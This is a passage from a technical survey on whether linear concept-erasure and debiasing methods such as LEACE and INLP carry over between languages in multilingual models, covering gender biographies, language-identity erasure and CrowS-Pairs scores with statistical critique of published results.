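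If the encoding is partly shared, pooling more source languages should shrink the remainder until it levels off. As the number of languages grows, their specific parts average out and the estimate approaches the common direction. The accuracy of the retrained probe then falls toward 81.4%, but not below it, because data from other languages can't reveal the part that only the target language uses.

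If researchers pool the languages under one set of binary labels, LEACE finds only one direction to remove. In the partly shared example, that direction is the average of the five languages' differences, and a new probe still reaches 78.8% in each of the five languages used to fit the eraser. To erase the attribute in all five, researchers have to compute the difference in each language and remove all five directions. In a sixth language, a new probe reaches 83.5% with either approach.

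Pooling can also confuse the attribute with language. Suppose two equally large sets of biographies are 80% women in one language and 20% in the other. The difference between the overall averages for women and men contains 0.6 times the difference between the two languages' averages. If the languages lie far apart, the supposed gender direction mostly separates the languages. Balancing the classes or centring each language first removes this problem.

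Two languages can't settle whether an encoding is partly shared or parallel with similar directions, because one can always split δₜ into a part along δₛ and a perpendicular rest, and call the first part shared. With many languages, a cosine of 0.8 between every pair would mean that the directions have a large component in common. If only related languages have similar directions, pooled erasure should work in Spanish when the pool includes Portuguese and largely fail when it includes no related language. Researchers can check this by holding out a whole language family. Steering results are weaker evidence, because adding a direction, like applying a probe, needs only rough alignment. In *PRISM*, for example, a direction pooled over five languages also works in Arabic, which wasn't in the pool.

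### Measuring what is left

An accuracy of 73% after erasure means little by itself. It could be close to the original accuracy, or to what a probe would score by always guessing the most common class. Residual decodability puts it on a scale between the two:

R = (accuracy after erasure − majority baseline) / (accuracy before erasure − majority baseline).

An R of 1 means erasure made no difference to the probe, and an R of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the majority class. In the example, R is 0.81 at a cosine of 0.8, 0.49 at 0.95 and 0.23 at 0.99.

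R rises with the strength of the encoding as well as with the angle between the languages' directions, so it doesn't measure the fraction of the encoding that the languages fail to share. With the cosine fixed at 0.95, R is 0.36 if the class averages are 2 units apart, 0.49 if they are 4 apart and 0.79 if they are 8 apart. Researchers therefore can't tell whether gender or sentiment has the better aligned directions by comparing their values of R. If the example's assumptions hold, they can convert both accuracies back into distances. The distance after erasure divided by the distance before it is the sine of the angle, whatever the original separation.

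Unequal class sizes also distort R. When the directions have a cosine of 0.95 and the class averages are 4 units apart, R is 0.49 with balanced classes. If one class makes up 80% of the examples, R falls to 0.16, although the geometry is the same. The best probe then scores 98.3% before erasure and 83.0% after it, against a majority baseline of 80%. Always guessing the larger class is already so accurate that, after erasure, the probe can improve on it only for the clearest members of the smaller class. Balanced test sets are the simplest remedy.

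The formula is unreliable when the probe barely works before erasure. If accuracy is 52% before erasure and 51% after it, with a baseline of 50%, R is 0.5, but the one-point difference could easily be chance. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) shows a similar problem in probe transfer. Across all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages, transfer accuracy fell with typological distance, a measure of how much the languages' structures differ (r = −0.66). But in four of the languages, the probe was at or below chance even on its own language, so the low transfer scores from these four are not evidence for or against shared structure. Languages less like the rest of the sample also had probes that did worse on their own language (r = −0.74), which could produce part of the apparent effect of distance. Small training sets don't obviously explain the weak probes, since the Basque probe had the fewest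 examples, 163, and still reached 75.5%.

### Controls

After erasure, a frozen probe shows whether the edit would disrupt an existing classifier. Finding out whether the attribute is still there requires a new probe trained on edited target-language data. In the tilted example, the frozen source probe falls to 50% accuracy in the target language once its direction is removed, regardless of the angle. A study that used only this probe would report perfect erasure even at a cosine of 0.8, where a retrained probe gets 88.5%.

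The experiments treat an eraser fitted on the target language itself as the most that an eraser from another language could be expected to achieve. Even this eraser may not remove the property completely, because it depends on estimated averages. If the vectors in the example have 768 dimensions and the eraser is fitted on 800 texts, half from each class, sampling error tilts the estimated direction by about 26 degrees, and the best possible probe would still score about 81% on new texts. With 32,000 texts, it would score about 56%. Real representations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which makes the error smaller, but small samples can still make an eraser look as though it doesn't transfer.

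This benchmark can mislead if the eraser and the new probe use the same training examples. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal in those examples, so logistic regression learns a constant prediction and in-language erasure looks perfect however small the sample. Across languages, the probe trains on examples the eraser never saw, so it can also pick up the eraser's sampling error. A fair comparison requires fitting the eraser and the probe on separate data in both cases.

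A random-subspace control, as in amnesic probing, has to remove as many directions as the erasure method does. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, in which LEACE removed 17 dimensions and 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. The random control removed 18, so it was a fair comparison for LEACE but removed far too few dimensions to be one for INLP. Even after INLP, the probe stayed above the majority baseline. The methods also disagreed about where BERT relies on part of speech, since word prediction dropped most at layer 6 after INLP and at layer 11 after LEACE.

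In the idealised example, removing 360 random directions out of 768 would delete 47% of the squared class difference, and a retrained probe would still score 92.8%, so the number of directions removed can't by itself explain a large fall in the probe's score after INLP. Real representations are less uniform, so experimenters have to run the random-direction control rather than calculate its result.

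Repeated data splits show how much the result depends on chance. With 1,000 test examples and an accuracy near 75%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 percentage points, or about 0.06 in R for the example. Training different erasers adds more variation. If the texts are translations of each other, all versions of a text should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the training data for a probe or eraser may include a translation of a test item.

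Results for different language pairs are not independent, because each language appears in many pairs. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, one fitted slope was significant when each pair counted as a separate observation (p = 0.0006), but not when the 17 languages were the unit of analysis (p = 0.155).

A nonlinear probe's result is hard to interpret without the in-language benchmark, because a linear eraser can leave nonlinear information in its own language too. If a neural probe recovers gender from French text equally well after a French eraser and after an English one, the remaining information is not evidence that erasure failed to transfer. Even a chain of linear classifiers can act as a nonlinear probe. *LEACE* notes that the probabilities from a multiclass logistic regression can leak the removed information to a second classifier trained on them.

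### Language identity as a test case

Language identity is a convenient test of these measurements because every text comes with a label. But it involves a different kind of transfer. The erased attribute is the language itself, so researchers fit the eraser on one collection of texts and test it on another, or on languages not used to fit it.

*Beyond Accuracy* uses 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English and machine translations of them into ten other languages. For each of four language models, it averages the representations of each language and finds the directions, at most ten, along which the eleven averages differ. It then projects these directions out of the representations of another collection, 250 grade-school problems professionally translated into the same eleven languages, and tests how well a logistic regression can still identify the language. The test uses five-fold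 cross-validation, with all translations of a problem in the same fold.

The table gives the accuracy at one middle layer of each model after ten directions were removed. Before removal, every model scored 100%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 9%.

| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed, % | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed, % | Frozen probe, random directions removed, % | Retrained probe, language directions removed, % |
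|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The edit appears to remove most of the language information in three of the models when measured with the frozen probe, but the retrained probe can still identify the language almost perfectly. Its accuracy never fell below 99.7% across all the layers, strengths and numbers of directions tested, including removals of up to 100 directions found by comparing translations of the same problem.

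The high-variance control removes the ten directions along which the representations vary most, without using language labels. This disrupts the frozen probes about as much as removing the language directions does. Random directions are a weak control because most of them carry little variation. An edit that lowers probe performance more than removing random directions does therefore hasn't been shown to target the right property.

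The retrained result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem applies to the competition problems and the probes were trained on the grade-school ones. For the competition problems, the ten directions contain every difference between the eleven averages, so removing them should leave a linear probe with nothing to learn. The averages evidently differ between the two collections in ways that the ten directions miss. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that the subspace doesn't contain all the language information. Its experiment also clearly shows an eraser failing to transfer between two kinds of mathematics problem. A probe trained and tested on separate competition problems would show how much of the remainder comes from the change of collection.

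Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, report the opposite result for two models that match captions to images, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2. Before erasure, a logistic regression could tell which of 13 languages a caption was in, with 99.8% accuracy for one model and 99.7% for the other. After LEACE removed 12 directions, accuracy fell to between 3% and 5%, below the chance level of 7.7%. They fitted the eraser on translated COCO captions and tested it on captions from XM3600, so the erasure seems to have carried over between collections.

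The strength of this evidence depends on which data the new classifier was trained on. According to the main description, classifiers were trained on COCO and tested on XM3600, but according to a footnote about the erasure, the classifier was refitted on XM3600. If it was trained on the same erased COCO captions that were used to fit the eraser, it had nothing to learn from, and a score near chance was inevitable. If it was trained on XM3600, the result is good evidence of transfer. INLP has no such guarantee. Removing 12 directions with INLP left accuracy at 96% in MetaCLIP-2 and 98% in SigLIP-2, and removing 128 still left it at 47% and 50%.

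The main purpose of the experiment was to test an explanation for poor image search in languages with little training data. Perhaps the language signal crowds out the content of the caption. Han and colleagues measured how often the models ranked the correct caption first for an image:

| Model and languages | Original, % | After LEACE, % | After removal of 12 random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
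| MetaCLIP-2, six high-resource languages | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| MetaCLIP-2, five low-resource languages | 44.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| SigLIP-2, six high-resource languages | 63.3 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP-2, five low-resource languages | 21.7 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

Removing the language directions had little more effect than removing random ones, so the linear language signal in the final vectors does not explain why the low-resource languages perform worse. Intervening earlier in the model had a much larger effect. Han and colleagues replaced the vector at the end of each Swahili caption, three layers before the final projection, with the corresponding vector from the English caption. In MetaCLIP-2, this raised the Swahili score from 22.1% to 69.1%.

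They could not extend the conclusion to nonlinear information. They trained a neural network to edit the vectors so that another network could no longer identify the language, but a newly trained network still identified it with 97.5% accuracy in MetaCLIP-2 and 98.2% in SigLIP-2. The edit also made image search worse, lowering the low-resource score in MetaCLIP-2 from 44.1% to 27.3%. Because the edit damaged the vectors without removing the language, this drop doesn't show that the models need nonlinear language information.

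*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found similarly small effects from erasing language on most translation searches. The study applied LEACE to a multilingual text model and tested 28 tasks that require finding the matching sentence in another language. The score (F1, from 0 to 1) changed by less than 0.01 on more than half of the tasks and didn't fall by more than 0.01 on any of them. A few scores rose a lot, including one that went from 0.283 to 0.500. So the language signal does interfere with some searches, and an average over many tasks could hide this.

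An eraser fitted to remove language identity may work less well on languages it has never seen. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* fits LEACE on 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages and applies it to a different collection that also includes six new languages. In two-dimensional plots, the edited sentences from the original 12 languages are mixed together, while those from the six new ones still cluster somewhat by language. A plot is weaker evidence than a retrained probe, but the pattern is what the transfer condition predicts. The averages of 12 languages differ along at most 11 independent directions, and the average of a thirteenth can differ from theirs along a direction that the eraser does not remove. A binary attribute such as gender has the same two classes in every language, so a new language need not add a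 direction.

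## Gender in English, French and Spanish biographies

Gonen and colleagues tested whether individual languages have gender directions of their own. They fitted gender probes and gender erasers to mBERT's vectors for English, French and Spanish biographies, then applied each to the other two languages. The probes transferred much better than the erasers, and they concluded that the languages share a few strong gender directions and that each also has weaker ones of its own. The measurements rule out a fully shared encoding, but they fit more than one account of what the languages share.

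### The biographies

The English texts come from a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues built in 2019. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for two capitalised words followed by "is a" and an occupation. Zhao and colleagues collected French, Spanish and German biographies in a similar way from crawls dated 2014 to 2018, searching for both the masculine and feminine forms of each occupation. The sets therefore describe different people and are not translations of each other.

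Scripts assigned the gender labels from names and pronouns, so the labels record how a text refers to someone.

The datasets weren't available online, so Gonen and colleagues ran the original collection scripts. This produced too few German biographies to use. They also dropped every profession with fewer than 500 examples.

| Language | Biographies | Women | Men | Majority baseline, % | Professions |
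|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 255,682 | 118,344 | 137,338 | 53.7 | 28 |
| French | 42,773 | 12,196 | 30,577 | 71.5 | 19 |
| Spanish | 46,931 | 12,867 | 34,064 | 72.6 | 27 |

The English set is about six times the size of the French one and has nearly equal numbers of men and women, whereas men outnumber women by more than 2.5 to 1 in the French and Spanish sets. Gonen and colleagues used 65% of each set for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing, with the same mix of professions in each part.

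### Probes transfer, but erasers mostly do not

For the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on the averaged last-layer vectors of one language and used it unchanged on the others.

| Tested on | English probe, % | French probe, % | Spanish probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| French | 96.0 | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| Spanish | 84.0 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

A probe from another language scores less than three percentage points below the language's own probe in every case. Every probe, including the Spanish one, scores lower on Spanish than on English or French.

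In the second experiment, they ran 100 rounds of INLP on each language, with an SVM as the classifier. This removed 100 of the 768 dimensions. They then measured how well a logistic regression could predict gender from the edited vectors.

| Tested on | Before, % | After English INLP, % | After French INLP, % | After Spanish INLP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
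| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Each eraser reduces accuracy in its own language to the majority baseline. English accuracy falls from 99.3% to 53.7% after English INLP, but only to 98.1% after Spanish INLP.

Measured in points, English INLP affects French and Spanish about equally, lowering accuracy by 2.7 and 2.9. But Spanish accuracy was only 13 points above its majority baseline before the erasure, compared with 26 points for French. Residual decodability takes this into account:

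| Tested on | INLP fitted on | Fall in accuracy, points | Residual decodability, % | Distance between the classes left, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 1.7 | 96 | 80 |
| English | Spanish | 1.2 | 97 | 84 |
| French | English | 2.7 | 90 | 81 |
| French | Spanish | 2.9 | 89 | 80 |
| Spanish | English | 2.9 | 78 | 85 |
| Spanish | French | 3.1 | 76 | 84 |

By this measure, the results vary much more than the raw accuracies do. An English eraser leaves 90% of the decodable gender information in French and 78% in Spanish.

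The last column corrects for the initial strength of the encoding and for the class sizes, which also affect how well gender can still be decoded after erasure. It converts each accuracy into a distance between the average vectors for women and men, assuming normal distributions as in the tilted-direction example but using the real class sizes. The six values lie between 80% and 85%. So the lower figures for Spanish mostly reflect a weaker signal and an unbalanced dataset. They probably don't mean that Spanish shares more of its gender encoding with English than French does.

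Some of the small decline may have nothing to do with gender. Gonen and colleagues did not report how removing 100 random directions affects these accuracies. Under the same assumptions, removing them would leave 93% of the distance and lower accuracy by about 0.4 points in English, 0.8 in French and 1.3 in Spanish. These drops are between a quarter and almost half of the declines they measured.

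The unbalanced classes also make the in-language results in French and Spanish less conclusive than they look. If INLP left the Spanish classes half a standard deviation apart, about a quarter of their original distance, the best probe would score 72.8%, barely above the 72.6% baseline. In English, the same separation would raise accuracy noticeably, from 53.7% to 60%.

Gonen and colleagues also measured how accurately a classifier could still predict professions. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish after in-language INLP, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points after INLP from another language. Each eraser removes the same number of dimensions, so that number alone can't explain the larger in-language losses, which Gonen and colleagues attribute to the correlation between gender and profession in each dataset.

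### How much the gender subspaces overlap

The 100 directions that INLP removes span what Gonen and colleagues call a language's gender subspace. They measured how much two of these subspaces overlap in three steps, here for English and French:

1. Project the English vectors onto the English gender subspace, which keeps only the 100 English directions.
2. Remove the 100 French directions from the result.
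3. Measure how much variance is left, using principal component analysis to show how it is distributed.

For all three pairs of languages, the second step removed some of the variance but not all of it, so the two subspaces were neither perpendicular nor identical.

Some overlap is inevitable, because removing any 100 directions out of 768 deletes about 13% of the variance on average. Gonen and colleagues therefore repeated the second step with random directions. The French gender directions removed more variance than the random ones, so the number of directions removed doesn't fully explain the overlap. As a sanity check, they also removed the English directions from their own subspace, which left no variance, as expected.

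In another control, the English gender subspace contained much more of the variance than a random subspace of the same size. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this is because gender is prominent in texts about people. But an SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training vectors, so they tend to point in directions in which the vectors vary a lot, even if the labels are meaningless. If English and French vectors vary most along similar directions, their SVM directions will overlap for that reason too.

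The overlap test therefore needs random directions that also tend towards high variance, like those Haghighatkhah and colleagues used in their experiments on word vectors. Another option is to shuffle the gender labels of the French biographies and run INLP on them. The overlap that remains with shuffled labels is unrelated to gender.

### The first three classifiers

INLP finds its directions in order, starting with the one that predicts gender best. Gonen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each of the 100 English classifiers and each of the 100 French ones. The three highest of the 10,000 values were between the first classifiers in each language (0.777), the second classifiers (0.597) and the third classifiers (0.453). The average absolute cosine over all pairs was 0.037.

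Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.029 for 768 dimensions. A value of 0.037 corresponds to random directions in about 465 dimensions. Language-model vectors vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, so most of the English and French classifiers are about as similar as expected by chance.

Even the first pair is 39 degrees apart. The share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 60% for the first pair, 36% for the second and 21% for the third.

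Gonen and colleagues also tested each round's classifier on the other languages. The first two or three classifiers predicted gender about as well in those languages as in the one they were trained on. Later classifiers did clearly worse in the other languages.

Gonen and colleagues explain the whole pattern by suggesting that the languages share some gender directions but not others. Probes transfer well because the strongest directions are shared. French INLP removes these shared directions and those specific to French, but it misses the weaker directions specific to English, which a new English probe can use to recover gender. This explanation would also fit Antverg and Belinkov's (2022) finding that models encode gender partly in the same neurons across languages. Gonen and colleagues cite that study as the only earlier work on the question.

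### Are the later directions noise?

INLP produces a new direction in every round, whether or not any gender information is left. Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds in every language, even where fewer were enough, so that the subspaces would be the same size. Once the information is gone, a classifier can only fit chance patterns in the training sample. There is no reason to expect these patterns to match between two languages, or even between two samples from the same language. A low cosine between the 60th English and the 60th French classifier is therefore poor evidence that either language encodes gender in its own way.

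In word-vector experiments, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that random projections improved the match with human similarity judgments about as much as INLP did. This is the best evidence that INLP's late rounds act like noise. Most of INLP's improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance. When they stopped INLP after eight rounds and removed 27 random directions instead, the average correlation over 500 runs was 0.486, almost the same as after the full 35 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues list Gonen and colleagues' experiment among the studies that use INLP to analyse models, and recommend mean projection for future work of this kind.

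mBERT's vectors may behave differently from these word vectors, and later rounds aren't always useless. On English biographies encoded with BERT, Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared 28 mean projections, one for each profession, with 300 rounds of INLP. Mean projection reduced the TPR gap by 52%, while INLP reduced it by 64%. It is unclear whether the extra reduction comes from gender information or from removing so many more directions.

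The tests of individual classifiers also suggest that they learn more than noise, at least in the rounds just after the third. If Gonen and colleagues measured the in-language scores on held-out biographies, a classifier that does better in its own language must have learned something that holds beyond its training sample, though this could be a feature of the dataset rather than of the language.

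Noise also can't explain why removal mostly fails to transfer. A new English probe reaches 97.6% after French INLP, so the English vectors for women and men must still differ along some direction that French INLP didn't remove. This is true however many of the 100 French directions are meaningless. The noise objection therefore weakens only the argument about which directions are specific to a language.

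### Differences between the texts

English, French and Spanish express gender differently. In English, "his" and "her" give the gender of the person described. French "son" and "sa" agree with the thing possessed, and Spanish "su" does not vary with gender. Spanish also often omits the subject pronoun. But French and Spanish adjectives and many occupation nouns agree with the person's gender. A probe for the same label may therefore detect mostly pronouns in English and more agreement in Spanish.

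This may be why Spanish accuracy is lower, although mislabelled biographies would also lower it. The English accuracy of 99.3% suggests that the probe benefits from the words the scripts used to assign the labels. If so, erasers may fail to transfer partly because they remove traces of particular words. mBERT could still represent the idea of a woman or a man in the same way in all three languages.

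Zhao and colleagues created a version of the biographies without names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.". Repeating the experiment on these texts would reduce the influence of pronouns, but gender agreement would remain in French and Spanish, so the languages would still differ.

The datasets also differ in who they describe. The average difference between women's and men's vectors reflects both how their texts differ within a profession and how their professions differ. If nurses make up a larger share of the women in one dataset than in another, the overall gender directions will differ even if mBERT encodes gender identically in both. The profession results suggest that this matters, because in-language INLP damages profession prediction much more than INLP from another language does.

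Subtracting each profession's average vector before fitting the eraser can reduce this problem. The average is computed separately in each language, with women and men weighted equally. Ravfogel and colleagues address a similar problem by training each INLP classifier on a single profession, but Gonen and colleagues do not mention using this variant.

### Could one direction per language explain the results?

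Removing the difference between the class averages is enough to hide gender from linear probes. INLP may need many rounds only because its classifiers don't point exactly along that difference, as in the four-point example. This could also explain the falling cosines. If the English and French directions are tilted and the vectors are otherwise distributed similarly, the first classifiers would resemble each other and the later ones would become less similar.

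The simplest version of this explanation can be tested against the published numbers. If the classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every language, the accuracy of a frozen probe determines the angle between the two directions, and that angle determines how accurate a retrained probe can be after erasure.

| Tested on | Source language | Frozen probe, % | Retrained probe, predicted, % | Retrained probe after INLP, % |
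|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 98.1 | 90 | 97.6 |
| English | Spanish | 97.3 | 93 | 98.1 |
| French | English | 96.0 | 84 | 95.1 |
| French | Spanish | 94.6 | 89 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | English | 84.0 | 75 | 82.8 |
| Spanish | French | 84.1 | 75 | 82.6 |

The simple version predicts the general pattern that probes transfer well and removal is incomplete. But in every case, more gender information survives than it predicts, by about 5 to 11 points. The true discrepancy is probably larger, because INLP removed 100 directions and the prediction assumes that only one was removed.

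The assumption of equal spread is the most doubtful. Suppose the first coordinate responds to pronouns and the second to gender agreement. French biographies of women lie at (1, 1) and those of men at (−1, −1). English has no gender agreement, so English biographies of women lie at (1, 0) and those of men at (−1, 0). A French probe that adds the two coordinates classifies the English biographies perfectly. Removing the French direction moves the English biographies of women to (0.5, −0.5) and those of men to (−0.5, 0.5), so a new English probe can still separate them perfectly.

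In this case, each language has one gender direction, and the two are 45 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.71). The pronoun coordinate carries gender in both languages, so no gender coordinate is specific to English. Removal still fails completely. The results therefore don't require several shared directions, and a recovered English probe need not have used anything specific to English. The results do require the English and French gender directions to differ, which rules out a fully shared encoding for these texts. Entirely separate encodings are also unlikely, because the probes transfer well.

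### Which controls would separate the explanations

The most informative control would be to split the English biographies in half and run INLP on each half, giving two erasers for the same language. If the later classifiers from the two halves are as dissimilar as those from English and French, the low cosines come from noise. If they are clearly more similar, the later classifiers capture something stable about English biographies. Each half should contribute only about 28,000 training examples, to match the French training set, because smaller samples give noisier directions.

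Translating one half of the English biographies into French would help to separate the effect of language from that of content. An eraser could then be fitted on the untranslated half and tested on the translated half, which would differ in language but have the same mix of people and professions. If gender removal works much better on the translations than on the crawled French biographies, differences between the datasets caused much of the original failure. If it works no better, the difference between the languages is the more likely cause. Machine translation can change or omit gender, so someone would have to check the pronouns and agreement first.

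Neither control shows whether removing one direction per language is enough. To test this, one could remove only the difference between the French class averages and train a new English probe, then also remove 99 random directions and train another. If the second probe does no better than one trained after 100 rounds of French INLP, the extra INLP directions contain no further gender information shared with English. The random directions should be weighted towards high variance, for the reason given above. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection in amnesic probing and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem, and the same order would make sense here.

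### Newer models

Shao and colleagues ran a related test on English, German and French biographies with mBERT and seven LLaMA and Mistral models. They measured the TPR gap, which reflects how fairly a profession classifier treats women and men, not whether a new probe can still recover gender. Averaged over the eight models, SAL fitted on French narrowed the French gap by 2.9 points, while SAL fitted on English narrowed it by 0.6. In-language erasure thus also works better on average in newer models, but not consistently. SAL fitted on French narrowed the gap by 5.7 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B but widened it by 1.1 in instruction-tuned Mistral Nemo.

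## Stereotype scores after debiasing in another language

Gonen and colleagues trained new probes to test whether gender was still present after erasure. Most research on debiasing instead measures whether the language model still prefers stereotyped sentences. By that measure, debiasing in one language often appears to work in others.

### How CrowS-Pairs works

Most of these results use the benchmark *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers in the United States wrote sentences that express or contradict a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied each sentence and changed only the words that identify the group. One sentence describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist, and its pair says the same of a male one. After five other annotators checked each pair, 1,508 remained, covering nine types of bias. Of these, 262 concern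 gender, 516 race and 105 religion.

To score a sentence, one hides the words that both versions share, one at a time, and has the model predict each from the rest of the sentence. The score is the sum of the log probabilities:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | the other shared words, M),

where the uᵢ are the shared words and M is the set of words that differ. The model never has to predict M, so a sentence about John doesn't get a higher score just because John is a common name.

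The benchmark measures the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher score. A model with no preference would do this in 50% of pairs. The English version of BERT did it in 60.5% of all pairs and 58.0% of the gender pairs.

### What a score of 50% leaves open

A model can score 50% and still encode gender. The percentage counts only which sentence in each pair the model scores higher, so a model that strongly favors the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly disfavors it in the other half still gets 50%. Nangia and colleagues therefore point out that an unbiased model should also show only small differences between the two sentences. Conversely, an edit that shrinks every difference by 99% leaves the percentage unchanged if the model still favors the same sentence in each pair.

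The model's output layer, which turns the last vector into word probabilities, acts as a frozen probe, so it can stop responding to gender information that a newly trained probe would still detect.

A low bias score can also reflect poor comprehension rather than fairness. Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, measured bias in six multilingual models with a related score, where higher means more biased. Qwen 2.5 scored 26.4 in Chinese, one of its strongest languages, and 13.0 in Thai, which it doesn't officially support. Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to the model's failure to understand the sentences.

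The stereotypes are American, so a translated pair may express one that hardly exists where people speak the target language. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that such short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context.

### Early results in Chinese and Indian languages

In 2020, Liang, Dufter and Schütze used a method called DensRay to find the gender direction in English and applied it to Chinese. DensRay rotates the vector space so that its first coordinate follows the gender labels as closely as possible, which gives the direction to remove. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) count the transfer to Chinese as successful, along with ADELE, a 2021 method that transferred debiasing to six languages.

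*On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha et al., 2023) found less encouraging results for Indian languages, with only limited transfer. Distance from English probably doesn't fully explain this, because Chinese is at least as far from English as the Indian languages are.

### Five techniques in four languages

Reusens and colleagues compared five debiasing techniques on mBERT. Three techniques, SentenceDebias, INLP and DensRay, use 2.5% of the source-language Wikipedia text to find directions, which they project out of the last layer. The other two, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and dropout regularisation, continue the model's training on 10% of that Wikipedia. CDA adds copies of sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Dropout regularisation randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce the model's reliance on any one association.

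They applied each technique in English, French, German and Dutch and tested every edited model in all four languages, which gives 16 combinations of debiasing and test language. They used most techniques on gender, race and religion, but used DensRay only on gender because their version handles only two classes.

A French version of CrowS-Pairs already existed. For German and Dutch, they translated three random samples, each with 40 pairs per type of bias. They chose this size because scores on such samples correlated at more than 75% with scores on the full dataset.

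The table shows the results for SentenceDebias. The numbers are distances from 50% in percentage points, averaged over the samples and the three types of bias, so lower is better.

| Language used for debiasing | Tested on English | Tested on French | Tested on German | Tested on Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| English | 7.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| French | 6.9 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 14.9 |
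| German | 6.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| Dutch | 6.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 15.7 |

On average, SentenceDebias lowered the distance from 11.1 to 9.6 points. This is the 13% reduction that Reusens and colleagues report as evidence that debiasing transfers. But their average includes the four combinations in which the source and target languages are the same. Separating these from the other 12 gives a surprising result:

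| Technique | Reduction, all combinations, % | Same language, % | Different languages, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | 13.2 | 8.2 | 14.9 |
| Dropout regularisation | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| DensRay | 7.1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| INLP | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CDA | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Debiasing in the target language has hardly any advantage over debiasing in another language, and with SentenceDebias it does worse. In the biography experiments, by contrast, only erasure in the target language had much effect.

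Reusens and colleagues attribute the pattern to overcompensation, in which in-language debiasing is stronger and so can push a score past 50%. This is plausible in some cases. For example, French SentenceDebias moved the French gender score from 50.8% to 46.7%. But random variation in such small samples could also produce much of the pattern.

### Is 13% more than sampling error?

With 40 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. A gender bias score of 58%, like English BERT's, would be about one standard error from neutral. Detecting a bias of that size with 80% power takes around 300 pairs.

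Averaging distances from 50% creates a further problem, because chance can only move an unbiased model's score away from 50%. On 40 pairs, such a model's score would be 6.3 points from 50% on average. The published figures imply that Reusens and colleagues took the distance for each sample before averaging, so they should expect an average distance of 6.3 points from an unbiased model. With nine samples per language, the standard error of this average is about 1.6 points, or slightly more because the samples can overlap.

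English mBERT started at 6.1, so it had no measurable bias to remove, and the increases after debiasing are not evidence that the techniques made it more biased. French and Dutch started clearly above 6.3, and German somewhat above. SentenceDebias improved scores by 1.5 points on average, which is less than the 2.5 points that one pair is worth in a sample of 40.

The average also hides large differences between the types of bias. When the three samples are pooled, the average distance from 50% fell from 4.7 to 1.5 points for gender and from 17.9 to 15.7 for religion. For race it went from 9.5 to 9.7. The gender scores themselves are the most relevant to the question of a shared encoding:

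| Language used for SentenceDebias | English gender score, % | French, % | German, % | Dutch, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| English | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| French | 47.5 | 46.7 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| German | 45.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Dutch | 48.3 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 47.1 |

Pooling the samples lowers the standard error to about 4.6 points. Before debiasing, only German had a reasonably clear gender bias, at 2.4 standard errors above 50%. Dutch was 1.4 standard errors above 50%, and English and French were neutral.

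In German, the results do look like transfer. Debiasing in any of the three foreign languages lowers the score from 60.9% to between 50.9% and 53.4%. Sampling error matters less here than it does for a single score, because the same pairs are tested before and after the edit, and only pairs that switch sides affect the change. The standard error of the change would be 3.7 points if 20 of the 120 pairs switched, and 5.3 if 40 did. English debiasing lowered the German score by 9.2 points, which is between 1.7 and 2.5 of these standard errors. The results for the three foreign languages aren't independent, though, because they share the test pairs.

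The race scores are a rough control. Removing directions for race from the same layer left them roughly unchanged, so projection doesn't automatically push a model's score towards 50%. A proper control would remove random high-variance directions and measure the gender score, but Reusens and colleagues compare the techniques only with the unedited model.

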